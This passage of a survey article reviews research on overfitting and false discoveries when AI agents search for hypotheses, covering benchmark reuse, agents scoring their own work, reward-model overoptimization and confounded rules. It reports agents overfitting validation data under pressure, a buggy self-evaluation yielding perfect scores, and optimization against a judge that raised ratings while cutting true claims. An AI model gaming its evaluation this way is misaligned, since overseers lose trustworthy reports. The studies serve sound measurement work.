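Liu found a larger effect from mild framing. One sentence saying that earlier research supported or contradicted the idea moved the share of positive conclusions from 32 to 61 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 34 to 87 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra. Liu's agents had to decide how much evidence was enough, and earlier supporting research is a legitimate reason to require less. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* had to estimate the same specified quantity, which left less room for that judgment.

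An analysis can also be wrong without any search or pressure. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents 425 tasks drawn from published research and teaching materials. Each task gives an agent one hypothesis and one dataset and asks for a p-value and a conclusion. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached the right conclusion on 93 percent of the easier tasks and 58 percent of the harder ones. Its p-value was also close to the correct one on only 65 percent of the easier tasks and 31 percent of the harder ones. For a correct p-value of 0.04, "close" means between about 0.011 and 0.05.

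In one example, GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values in cancer data but still used a method whose results such values can distort, and it reported a relationship that a more suitable test did not support. Miao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Fisher-R1, on simulated tasks with known answers. It reached the right conclusion on 66 percent of the harder tasks and produced a p-value close to the correct one on 33 percent. Corrections for multiple testing assume that the original p-values are correct, but these results suggest that automated analyses often produce incorrect ones.

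### Missed effects and unknown base rates

A procedure that always answers "no effect" never gives a false positive, so a low false-positive rate on data without an effect does not show that a procedure is useful. Liu therefore also gave the agents data in which one predictor explained 1 percent of the variation in returns. In one experiment, Liu told three agents to claim success only if they could reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for everything they had tried.

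| Agent | False positives without the instruction | With it | Real effects detected without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

With the instruction, all three agents look excellent on the data without an effect, but the detection rates show that two of them had become so cautious they missed nearly all the real effects. A conventional test set to a 1 percent false-positive rate would have detected about 25 percent of those effects. Liu also tested the agents' forecasts on later data the agents had not seen, which kept false positives at or below 5 percent but detected only 25 to 28 percent of the real effects.

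These experiments also cannot show what proportion of hypotheses in a real search are false, which affects the share of false discoveries, as in the POPPER example. With the same 60 percent power and the 11.1 percent false-positive rate from the ten-round experiments, 62 percent of discoveries will be false if one hypothesis in ten is true, but 16 percent if half are true. Reducing the false-positive rate to 6.8 percent lowers these figures to 50 and 10 percent, so the quality of the proposer's hypotheses can matter more than the correction.

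An effect of exactly zero is uncommon in real data, because two text collections usually differ at least slightly in most respects. Many significant results from large samples will therefore be true but may be too small to matter. Shuffling data or assigning groups at random also removes any link that a third factor could create between a feature and an outcome, so a search can pass every test on such data and still select a spurious feature when it runs on real data.

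## Experiments on how far search overfits a validation set

Most real datasets contain some true effects, so searching one will often find something that works. The winning score will still be too high on average, and the worst-case formulas allow errors of tens of percentage points in a long adaptive search. Measured errors have usually been a few points or less, though most of these measurements used validation sets of thousands of examples.

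### A decade on the same test images

For about ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on two collections of labeled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Many teams tuned their models on the same test images, so the published accuracies could have overstated how well the models classify new images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took the images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions.

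Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field. Such a drop can have three causes: luck in drawing the new images, adaptation to the old ones, and a systematic difference between the two sets. Luck explains at most about one percentage point of the drop on ImageNet.

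To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if adaptation caused the drop, their accuracy should have fallen the most, but on CIFAR-10 it fell the least. An older, simpler method dropped from 85.6 to 73.1 percent, while the best model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest of its candidate images, the ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

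Because the difficulty of the images changed, the drop could still include a small effect of adaptation. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winners. Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

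They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. Public and private scores agreed closely across the submissions in all but one, where the test set had not been split properly at random. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which should show the most overfitting, the effect was typically under one percentage point. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But with 200,000 test cases, even a gap too small to matter is statistically significant.

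Roelofs and colleagues found that several of the competitions with large gaps had very small public test sets, with 90, 209 and 400 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so they contained much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated recordings would. Hypothesis searches often use validation sets of a few hundred examples or fewer. A collection of reviews written mostly by a few people has the same weakness as the brain recordings.

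Horia Mania and colleagues proposed in 2019 that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which could explain the good results on large test sets. This matches the earlier calculation that the best score is less inflated when rules overlap. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer of tuning a model's settings by validation score. Overfitting was common and usually mild, but it was sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

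### Research agents that score their own work

AI agents can now run this kind of search themselves. In MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions, an agent writes code, trains models and submits predictions. It earns a medal if its predictions would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better combination of search method and editing steps raised the rate of earning medals on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6 to 47.7 percent.

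They also measured what the agents lost by choosing their final submission by validation score. According to the summary in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen by test score.

That figure overstates the overfitting, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test set. In the earlier example of 60 rules of varying quality, the validation winner averages 54.3 percent on 200 new test cases, while the highest of the 60 test scores would average 61.4 percent, even though nobody revised a rule after seeing its score.

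Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected a different problem, that a mediocre model could win because its validation split happened to be easy. Earlier agents had calculated their own validation scores, often on a new random split of the data for each candidate. For their agent, AIRA2, they fixed a single split before the search. The agent trains models on 80 percent of the labeled data, a separate program scores candidates on another 10 percent, and the last 10 percent serves only to choose the final submission after the search. The agent sees the scores from the search but not the labels used to compute them.

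They compared this protocol with the older arrangement on 30 competitions, with three runs of each. The results are percentile ranks, so a rank of 70 means the agent would have beaten about 70 percent of the human entrants.

| Time allowed | Hidden, fixed evaluation | Agent's own evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

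The advantage is clear at all three times, given standard errors of about four points on each figure. Most of it was present after three hours, so long searches cannot be the main cause. Under the older arrangement, two more days of searching after the first day brought no improvement.

After 24 hours, the agent had won gold at almost the same rate with the new protocol (32.2 percent of runs) as without it (30.7 percent), so the protocol may have helped mainly by preventing bad failures. In some of these failures, a bug in the agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data. No later candidate could beat that score, so the search made no further progress.

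Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation, rather than memorization of the validation data, caused the decline that earlier work had called overfitting. Their best evidence comes from choosing final submissions in two ways under the new protocol, by the scores that had guided the search and by scores on the untouched 10 percent. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and both kept improving with time. Choosing by test score would have gained only about four percentile points. They add that memorization could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

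The comparison in the table changes several things at once. Under the older arrangement, the agents chose their own splits, calculated their own scores, could see the validation labels, and had no separate data for the final choice. Using separate data for the final choice seems to have contributed little to the gain. The experiment does not show how much of the rest came from fixed splits and how much from protection against bugs or gaming.

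Picking a model because its validation split was easy is a form of the winner's curse. Scoring every candidate on the same validation set reduces this effect, because the scores of similar candidates then share most of their random error. If a program scored each candidate on a separate set of cases, similar candidates would inflate the best score as much as unrelated ones do.

In other experiments with research agents, validation scores were also a good guide when the evaluation was sound. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent generated 15 candidates at each step of its search. It reached a final score of 0.684 with no guidance in choosing among them, 0.748 when choosing by validation score, and 0.759 when choosing by test score. Choosing by validation score therefore achieved about 85 percent of the gain from choosing by test score.

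*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found larger discrepancies. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning research tasks without access to the test data. The agents' average improvements on test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 on a common scale, and the average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. Depending on the agent, the gap was 13 to 30 percent of the improvement. The gap includes differences in both directions, however, so part of it is ordinary noise. Runs with larger gaps did not have significantly worse test results.

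A longer search can also produce gains that carry over to other tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent propose 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. The system accepted seven, each because it raised a grade based on data hidden from the agent under revision, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent and the one from step 47 both outperformed the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent had a higher grade than the step-47 agent but beat it on only two of the four benchmarks, so some of the later rise in the grade may have been due to luck or specific to the tasks used for grading.

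### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested a possible reason why benchmark scores hold up so well. A successful strategy that can be described in a short message cannot contain much detail about particular validation examples, which is the idea behind the description-length bound given earlier. Their eight tasks included predicting income from census data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying and generating images, and modeling language.

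In each task, a Claude Opus agent called the explorer edited training code over up to several hundred attempts and received a validation score for each. Whenever an attempt set a new record, a second agent described the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then built a model using only that description and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code, its notes or any validation data.

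For 38 of 41 records, the reproducer's model scored no more than 5 percent below the explorer's on the validation set. In the other three, which came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the short description left out details that mattered. The total was also 38 when the description could be up to 64 tokens long. The explorer's validation and holdout results were also close on all eight tasks.

The 5 percent margin is generous for two of the tasks. On the film reviews, the agents' best models reached about 94 percent accuracy, so a reproducer could pass with 89.5 percent, and reproducers with no description averaged 91.1 percent. On the census task, the threshold was about 78 percent, and reproducers with no description averaged 79.2 percent. The eight records from these two tasks would probably have passed without a description. Excluding them leaves 30 successes out of 33.

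One language-modeling strategy gives stronger evidence. It differed from the starting code in about 30 choices, and its description was 64 tokens long. Bertran and colleagues shortened the description step by step. Performance held at 16 tokens, so most of the description was unnecessary. At 8 tokens, the description no longer included the batch size and two other important settings, and performance dropped sharply.

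They also ran the explorer with their one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, the explorer did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorers to maximize only validation accuracy and let them read the validation examples and labels. For five tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and for two of those they added wrong labels that a model could fit only by memorizing them. The explorers soon began training their models on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result.

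None of those 38 advantages remained after compression. Even with 128 tokens, the reproducer fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer's validation score every time. It also fell short on 6 of the 64 other records, so failure to reproduce a result is a good warning of overfitting but not proof of it.

### Short rules and a few hundred examples

This test would not detect the winner's curse in a list of short rules. A rule such as "mentions the price of parking" is already shorter than 32 tokens, so a second agent could reproduce it exactly and get the same validation score, even if the rule had scored well by luck. Compression can expose a model that has memorized validation examples, but detecting a short rule's inflated score requires new data.

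Overfitting also depends on the size of the validation set. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, or five million tokens for language modeling. Suppose a program scores the 60 rules from the earlier example on 5,000 cases instead of 200. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 0.7, so differences in quality account for 89 percent of the variance in the scores instead of 24 percent. The winner scores 56.9 percent on average and has a true accuracy of 56.4 percent, so it loses half a point on new data instead of seven.

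Real effects were also large in those experiments. On the synthetic gene-expression task, accuracy rose from about 57 percent for the first model to 75 percent for the best. The gain on the census task was only 3.5 points, but with 50,000 cases that was 20 times the standard error. Differences of a point or two between English rules would be much harder to detect with 200 cases. Trading research has a similar problem because effects are small and returns are noisy.

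The stress test included small validation sets, but the explorers could read them and were under pressure to exploit them. The test therefore does not show what happens when an agent searches for rules with 200 validation cases and sees only the scores.

How far search overfits also depends partly on how much the proposer learns from the examples it reads. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked language models for hypotheses with and without labeled examples. The five tasks were to recognize fake hotel reviews, unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and image questions that lead a model to describe objects that aren't there. They compared three ways of generating hypotheses with GPT-4o and measured the accuracy of single hypotheses on 308 to 800 test cases per task.

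| Method | Average accuracy without examples | Average accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| One request for five hypotheses | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| Three rounds of revision, guided by validation scores | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| HypoGeniC | 63.8% | 63.0% |

The examples made almost no difference, and even false labels did little harm. When the researchers swapped the real and fake labels, accuracy usually changed by less than 3 points, though it fell by about 4.5 points on the hotel reviews. A proposer that followed the swapped examples would have written rules that were wrong more often than right, but GPT-4o mostly wrote rules based on what it had already learned about fake reviews in training.

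This should reduce one kind of overfitting. If the labels hardly influence the proposer's hypotheses, those hypotheses are close to a list fixed in advance, and their number is a reasonable value for m. But if misleading labels have little effect on the proposer, correct labels that contradict its prior may also have little effect, which would make surprising discoveries less likely. The tasks also favored prior knowledge, since the datasets were public and most people could guess some of the patterns. On an unfamiliar dataset, the examples might matter much more.

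Validation scores helped more than examples did. With no examples in the prompt, the revision method improved average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.8 percent on test data not used in the search. Its validation sets held only 100 to 400 cases. Small validation sets can therefore guide a search to better rules, but Liu and colleagues do not report how far the selected rules' validation scores exceeded their test scores.

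Studies of prompt optimization report larger gains on validation examples than on test data. An optimized prompt, like a rule, is a short text that a program selects by its score, often on few examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 prompts that a language model had edited after seeing its successes and failures on the validation examples. Accuracy improved by an average of 7.9 points on those examples and 5.2 points on test data, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. The gap was small on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the gains were 2.9 and 2.6 points, and larger on the other benchmarks, where they were 15.0 and 8.9. Twelve edited prompts did better than the originals on the validation examples, and nine of these also did better on the test data. The other three each got one more test question wrong than the original prompt had.

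Very small validation sets rank prompts poorly. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared prompts' scores on small validation sets with their scores on up to 80 new cases. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median correlation was 0.20. This probably understates the relationship, because the new scores were also noisy and the comparison covered mainly prompts that had already scored well. The selected prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on new cases.

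In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking factual claims each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 new ones. With 24 examples, the standard error of each score is almost 10 percentage points, so the tie gave little information about which prompt was better.

A weak ranking can still lead to a good choice if some candidates are much better than the starting point. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 validation tasks to select prompts for an agent that writes research reports. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the winning candidate raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was larger on the validation tasks, a difference the researchers attribute to the small sample and a noisy judge.

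Some searches on small samples show hardly any gap. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes an automated system that used 150 notes to refine prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. The results were similar on 150 holdout notes and changed only slightly on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. But the study measured agreement between different prompts, and prompts that share a mistake will also agree on new notes.

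## Experiments on whether selected rules name the right feature

A rule can keep its full score on new data and still name the wrong feature. Suppose a search through graded essays returns the rule "essays that argue clearly get high grades". The rule may have scored well by chance, which a holdout will usually reveal. Clear argument may instead accompany something else that earns the grade, such as knowledge of the subject. Or the judge may mistake length for clarity, in which case the evidence links high grades to long essays. In the last two cases, the rule will also hold on new essays from the same course if the same judge scores them.

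### A confounded rule that passes every test

The table shows 1,000 invented essays. The grade depends only on quality, but strong writers also tend to write more.

| Quality | Length | Essays | High grades | Share with high grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Long | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Strong | Short | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Weak | Long | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Weak | Short | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All | Long | 500 | 340 | 68% |
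| All | Short | 500 | 160 | 32% |

A search with no measure of quality can use only the last two rows. The 36-point gap has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if a program had tested a million rules, this rule would easily pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁸. On a holdout of 1,000 more essays from the same course, the gap would fall between 30 and 42 points about 95 times in 100. A larger sample would only lower the p-value. Corrections and holdouts protect against gaps that arise by chance from the choice of essays, and this gap did not arise that way.

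The rule is useful for prediction, since guessing "high grade" for every long essay and "low grade" for every short one is right 68 percent of the time. But padding a weak essay leaves its chance of a high grade at 20 percent, an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

### A planted answer beside a more obvious one

Researchers can test whether a selected rule names the right feature by creating data in which they know the right answer. Zhong and colleagues built such a benchmark, SynD5, for D5. A language model wrote 300 pairs of text collections, and the two collections in each pair differ in two ways. For example, if the user asks about topic, collection A may be mostly about sports and B mostly about art, while every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French. The correct answer is "is sports-related". But language separates the collections perfectly, while 60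 to 100 percent of the texts have the planted topic, so a search that uses only the score will tend to return the difference in language.

The team compared systems given the user's goal with systems given only a general request to describe the difference. Some systems reported the hypothesis with the best score, and others reported one at random.

| Proposer | Goal, best score | Goal, random choice | No goal, best score | No goal, random choice |
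|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 8% | 15% | 5% |

With GPT-4 and selection by score, stating the goal raised the share of correct answers from 15 to 27 percent. Selection also helped, especially when the goal had already led the proposer toward the right kind of hypothesis. Even the best system was wrong on 73 percent of the problems, although another model graded the answers strictly, accepting only those equivalent to the planted one.

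The language difference in SynD5 is real, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a system answers the question the user asked. Stating a goal would not help in the essay example unless the user already suspected that length was misleading.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a proposer, Flan-T5, on its own judgments. The model wrote several descriptions of small groups of texts, scored them, and trained on the ones it scored highest. The validity score it gave its descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the score from human judges rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The human-judged improvement was statistically significant but only about a fifth as large, and the gap between the two scores widened from 0.15 to 0.27.

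People can also confirm a false rule, and Zhong and colleagues warn that the human raters' stereotypes could have produced the rule about women and family. They also say that their scores do not test for causation, and they advise against using D5 to fully automate scientific discovery.

### When more selection makes the winner worse

In the self-training experiment, human scores rose along with the model's own, but stronger selection can make human scores fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect in 2022 for reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the large one had labeled. They then generated n answers to a prompt,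 picked the one a small model scored highest, and looked up its gold score. As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell.

To measure the strength of selection, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from the original ones. For the best of n answers it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking every possible answer by score, with the rank u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over these ranks, while the best of n has a probability density of n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Because ln u averages −1/n for them, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

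If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline begins. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak comes at about 150 answers, for instance, the best of 1,000 keeps 95 percent of the maximum gain, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million answers. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

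Sampling luck alone cannot cause such a decline. The researchers attribute it mainly to selected answers unlike anything in the small reward model's training data.

The gold score in that study came from another model, but later experiments found the same pattern on questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer each question up to 512 times and used a small reward model to choose one. They also tested penalizing unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor.

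| Test | Reward model: best accuracy | Reward model: 512 answers | With penalty: best accuracy | With penalty: 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Choosing the most typical of 512 answers gave 22.1 percent on BBH-Hard, so using the reward model's scores made the selection worse there. In a search for hypotheses, a similar penalty would also count against surprising discoveries, because they are unusual too.

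The decline can occur even if correct answers score higher on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest score among the correct answers with the highest among the incorrect ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. With a few answers, the higher mean matters most. With many, the wider spread does, because it produces more extreme scores. If the correct answers have the higher mean and the incorrect ones the wider spread, the incorrect ones catch up at roughly

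n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for incorrect ones, the highest incorrect score should match the highest correct score at about 23 candidates. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2, this takes about 270,000 candidates. A judge of hypotheses would create the same risk if its scores for false rules varied more than its scores for true ones.

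Accuracy can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns. Yano and colleagues decide when to stop by fitting two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are correct, and assuming that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. This fails if the judge gives higher scores to wrong answers on average.

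### Hypotheses checked against complete tables

Judges' ratings of research hypotheses are hard to check, because usually nobody knows which hypotheses are true. Yang and Shi (2026) avoided this problem in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* by using two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 covers a family of small neural networks that differ in their components, and HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of another network. Each hypothesis states that a certain change helps more, or less, when another part of the network has a given setting. A program can check any such hypothesis exactly. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true, as are 41 of the 296 about HPOBench.

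The simplest procedure was a single request to a language model for ten claims. For comparison, Yang and Shi had Claude Opus repeatedly rewrite the instructions and steps around the claim-writing model, and kept changes that raised another Opus model's ratings for novelty and quality. The two ratings add up to a score between 2 and 20. Yang and Shi developed this second procedure with Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, then applied it unchanged to two other models and to HPOBench.

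| Table | Model writing the claims | True claims, simple request | True claims, optimized for judge | Judge's rating, simple request | Judge's rating, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% | 43% | not rated | not rated |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
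| HPOBench | Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The ratings rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points, while the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent. Yang and Shi later had the judge rate Sonnet's claims about NAS-Bench-201 as well, and the optimized claims again received higher ratings.

The rewritten instructions banned two types of claim because experts would find them obvious, and those were the types most often true. On HPOBench, the ban explains only part of the drop in true claims. Among the claims still allowed, 35 to 43 percent were true under the optimized procedure, compared with 80 to 96 percent after a simple request. A second judge, GPT, rated the optimized claims as more novel but lower in quality. All these results come from a single optimization run, so they show that optimizing for a judge can greatly reduce the share of true claims,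 but not how often this happens.

Selection worked much better in another run, where the optimizer's score came from the tables instead of a judge. In the resulting procedure, the model drafts 30 claims and then, in a separate step, is told to keep 10 that it rates at least 55 percent likely but predicts other models will rate as unlikely. With Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the share of true claims rose from 0.79 to 0.83. That gain is smaller than the difference between two batches of simple requests, which had shares of 0.79 and 0.74.

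The improvement was clearer in claims that other models had not expected to be true. Yang and Shi asked a panel of models to estimate the probability of every possible claim, adjusted the estimates to match how often such claims are true, and counted how many more of a run's claims were true than the panel predicted. This excess was 1.10 claims per run for simple requests, 1.32 for ten claims picked at random from the 30 drafts, and 2.87 for the ten that the procedure kept. Keeping the ten claims that the model considered most likely gave almost the same share of true claims, 0.82, but did not increase the excess.

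Yang and Shi chose the procedure after looking at 19 evaluations, so its first result may have been inflated by the winner's curse. On fresh runs, its advantage over simple requests fell only from 1.98 to 1.77 claims. But the advantage depends on a few claims that recur from run to run, and it nearly disappears without the ten most influential ones. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. When Yang and Shi asked Sonnet separately how likely each claim was, it rated only 27 percent of the claims it had kept as at least 55 percent likely, compared with 45 percent of those it had dropped.

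### A metric that confirmed a false gain

Yang and Shi's first measure of surprise was flawed. It counted true claims to which the panel had given a probability below 50 percent. But Yang and Shi had asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under the stated condition. They used 100 minus that answer as the probability that it was lower, which ignored the possibility of no meaningful difference. If a panel gives "higher" a probability of 20 percent, "lower" 10 percent and "no difference" 70 percent, the method gives "lower" a probability of 80 percent. A true claim that the effect is lower is then treated as expected, even though the panel thought it unlikely.

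More than half of the true claims in each table were "lower" claims, and the metric could not count any of them as surprising. This distorted a test of whether models do better after reading the results of 100 low-compute experiments. For Opus on NAS-Bench-201, the number of surprising true claims per run appeared to rise from 1.08 to 2.12 (p = 0.003). Reading the results had led Opus to increase its share of "higher" claims from 27 to 53 percent, and that shift accounts for 1.02 of the 1.04 additional surprising true claims per run.

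An outside audit pointed to the problem. When Yang and Shi asked the panel for all three probabilities, the gain for Opus became a loss of 0.75 claims per run. They had preregistered the original tests and confirmed the gain in three stages, but every stage used the same metric. They now recommend comparing the share of "lower" claims among all true claims with the share among true claims the metric can count, which requires no new experiments.

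### Comparing texts within groups

If researchers can measure the third factor, they can compare texts that match on it. In the essay example, long and short essays of the same quality have the same chance of a high grade, so the gap disappears. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* builds this comparison into the search. In its example from American politics, talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others, although the parks are not a partisan issue.

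The method starts with the text features used by HypotheSAEs. It groups the texts by a *covariate*, a background variable that the researcher chooses, and subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome. It then selects features that predict the remaining differences, giving small groups extra weight. The test used summaries of congressional bills with planted differences, some of them in topics that were rare in one collection. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how closely the output matched the planted answers. When those topics were rarest, the method scored 0.73 and the ordinary search scored 0.39. Listing the covariates in a language model's prompt without changing the statistics gave only 0.06.

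Researchers also need to know how the covariate works. In a second test, a planted difference had opposite directions before and after 2011. Subtracting averages scored 0.45, no better than the ordinary search at 0.48. A version that allowed each feature's effect to differ between periods scored 0.60, but it had done poorly in the first test. On real speeches and classroom transcripts, experts rated the hypotheses found only by the new method at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those found only by the ordinary search at 2.5. This evidence is weak because there were only two experts per dataset and five hypotheses from each method.

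Conditioning works only for covariates that someone has thought of and measured well. Suppose the teacher in the essay example has a quality rating that is right 80 percent of the time. Among essays with the same rating, long ones still get high grades 26 percentage points more often than short ones, compared with 36 points before the adjustment. Adjusting for too much can also hide a real effect. If writing more gave students room for better arguments, length would raise grades by improving quality, and comparing essays of the same quality would remove that effect.

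### Random assignment and held-out texts

Random assignment balances third factors that nobody has measured. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) describes a way to find out how a treatment changes what people write. A language model reads half of the texts from a randomized trial, along with each writer's group, and proposes themes that differ between the groups. A person who doesn't know which group each writer was in then scores the other half for these themes. Because the treatment was assigned at random, a reliable difference in a theme is an effect of the treatment.

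Held-out texts do not correct a judge's mistakes, and Modarressi and colleagues give the example of a judge that counts boats as cars. People can correct such errors by scoring a random sample of the held-out texts:

corrected gap = machine's gap − (average machine error in treated texts − average machine error in control texts)

For example, a machine may find cars in 30 percent of treated texts and 20 percent of control texts. If the human sample shows that it overcounts by 9 points in the treated texts and 1 point in the control texts, the corrected gap is 2 points instead of 10. The correction is right on average even when the machine is badly wrong, but it is imprecise when the human sample is small.

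A theme can also be true and caused by the treatment but be useless to researchers. For example, people who attend a job-training program may write that they attended one. Modarressi and colleagues therefore let researchers drop or reword themes before anyone opens the held-out data.

Their demonstration used 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had sorted into two groups by personal research interest. A language model correctly guessed the group for 86 percent of the held-out abstracts, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the larger group. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced as large an improvement. Nobody had assigned the abstracts to the groups at random, so the demonstration tests the search for differences but not the causal claim.

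A trial of this kind measures how a treatment changes texts, but the teacher in the essay example wants to know whether length affects grades. Testing that requires changing the length of essays.

### Changing the feature itself

The most direct test of a rule is to change the feature it names and see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write texts for this kind of test. One of its datasets contains public comments from city council meetings in California, each labeled civil or uncivil. The method finds features inside a language model that are associated with civility, then strengthens or weakens one of them while the model writes. Researchers could show the resulting comments to randomly chosen readers and ask how civil they are.

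Strengthening one feature of a text usually alters others. Adding polite phrases to a comment, for example, may also make it longer or more formal. Randomly assigning readers to the original or the edited comment does not separate the effects of these features, because the features change together.

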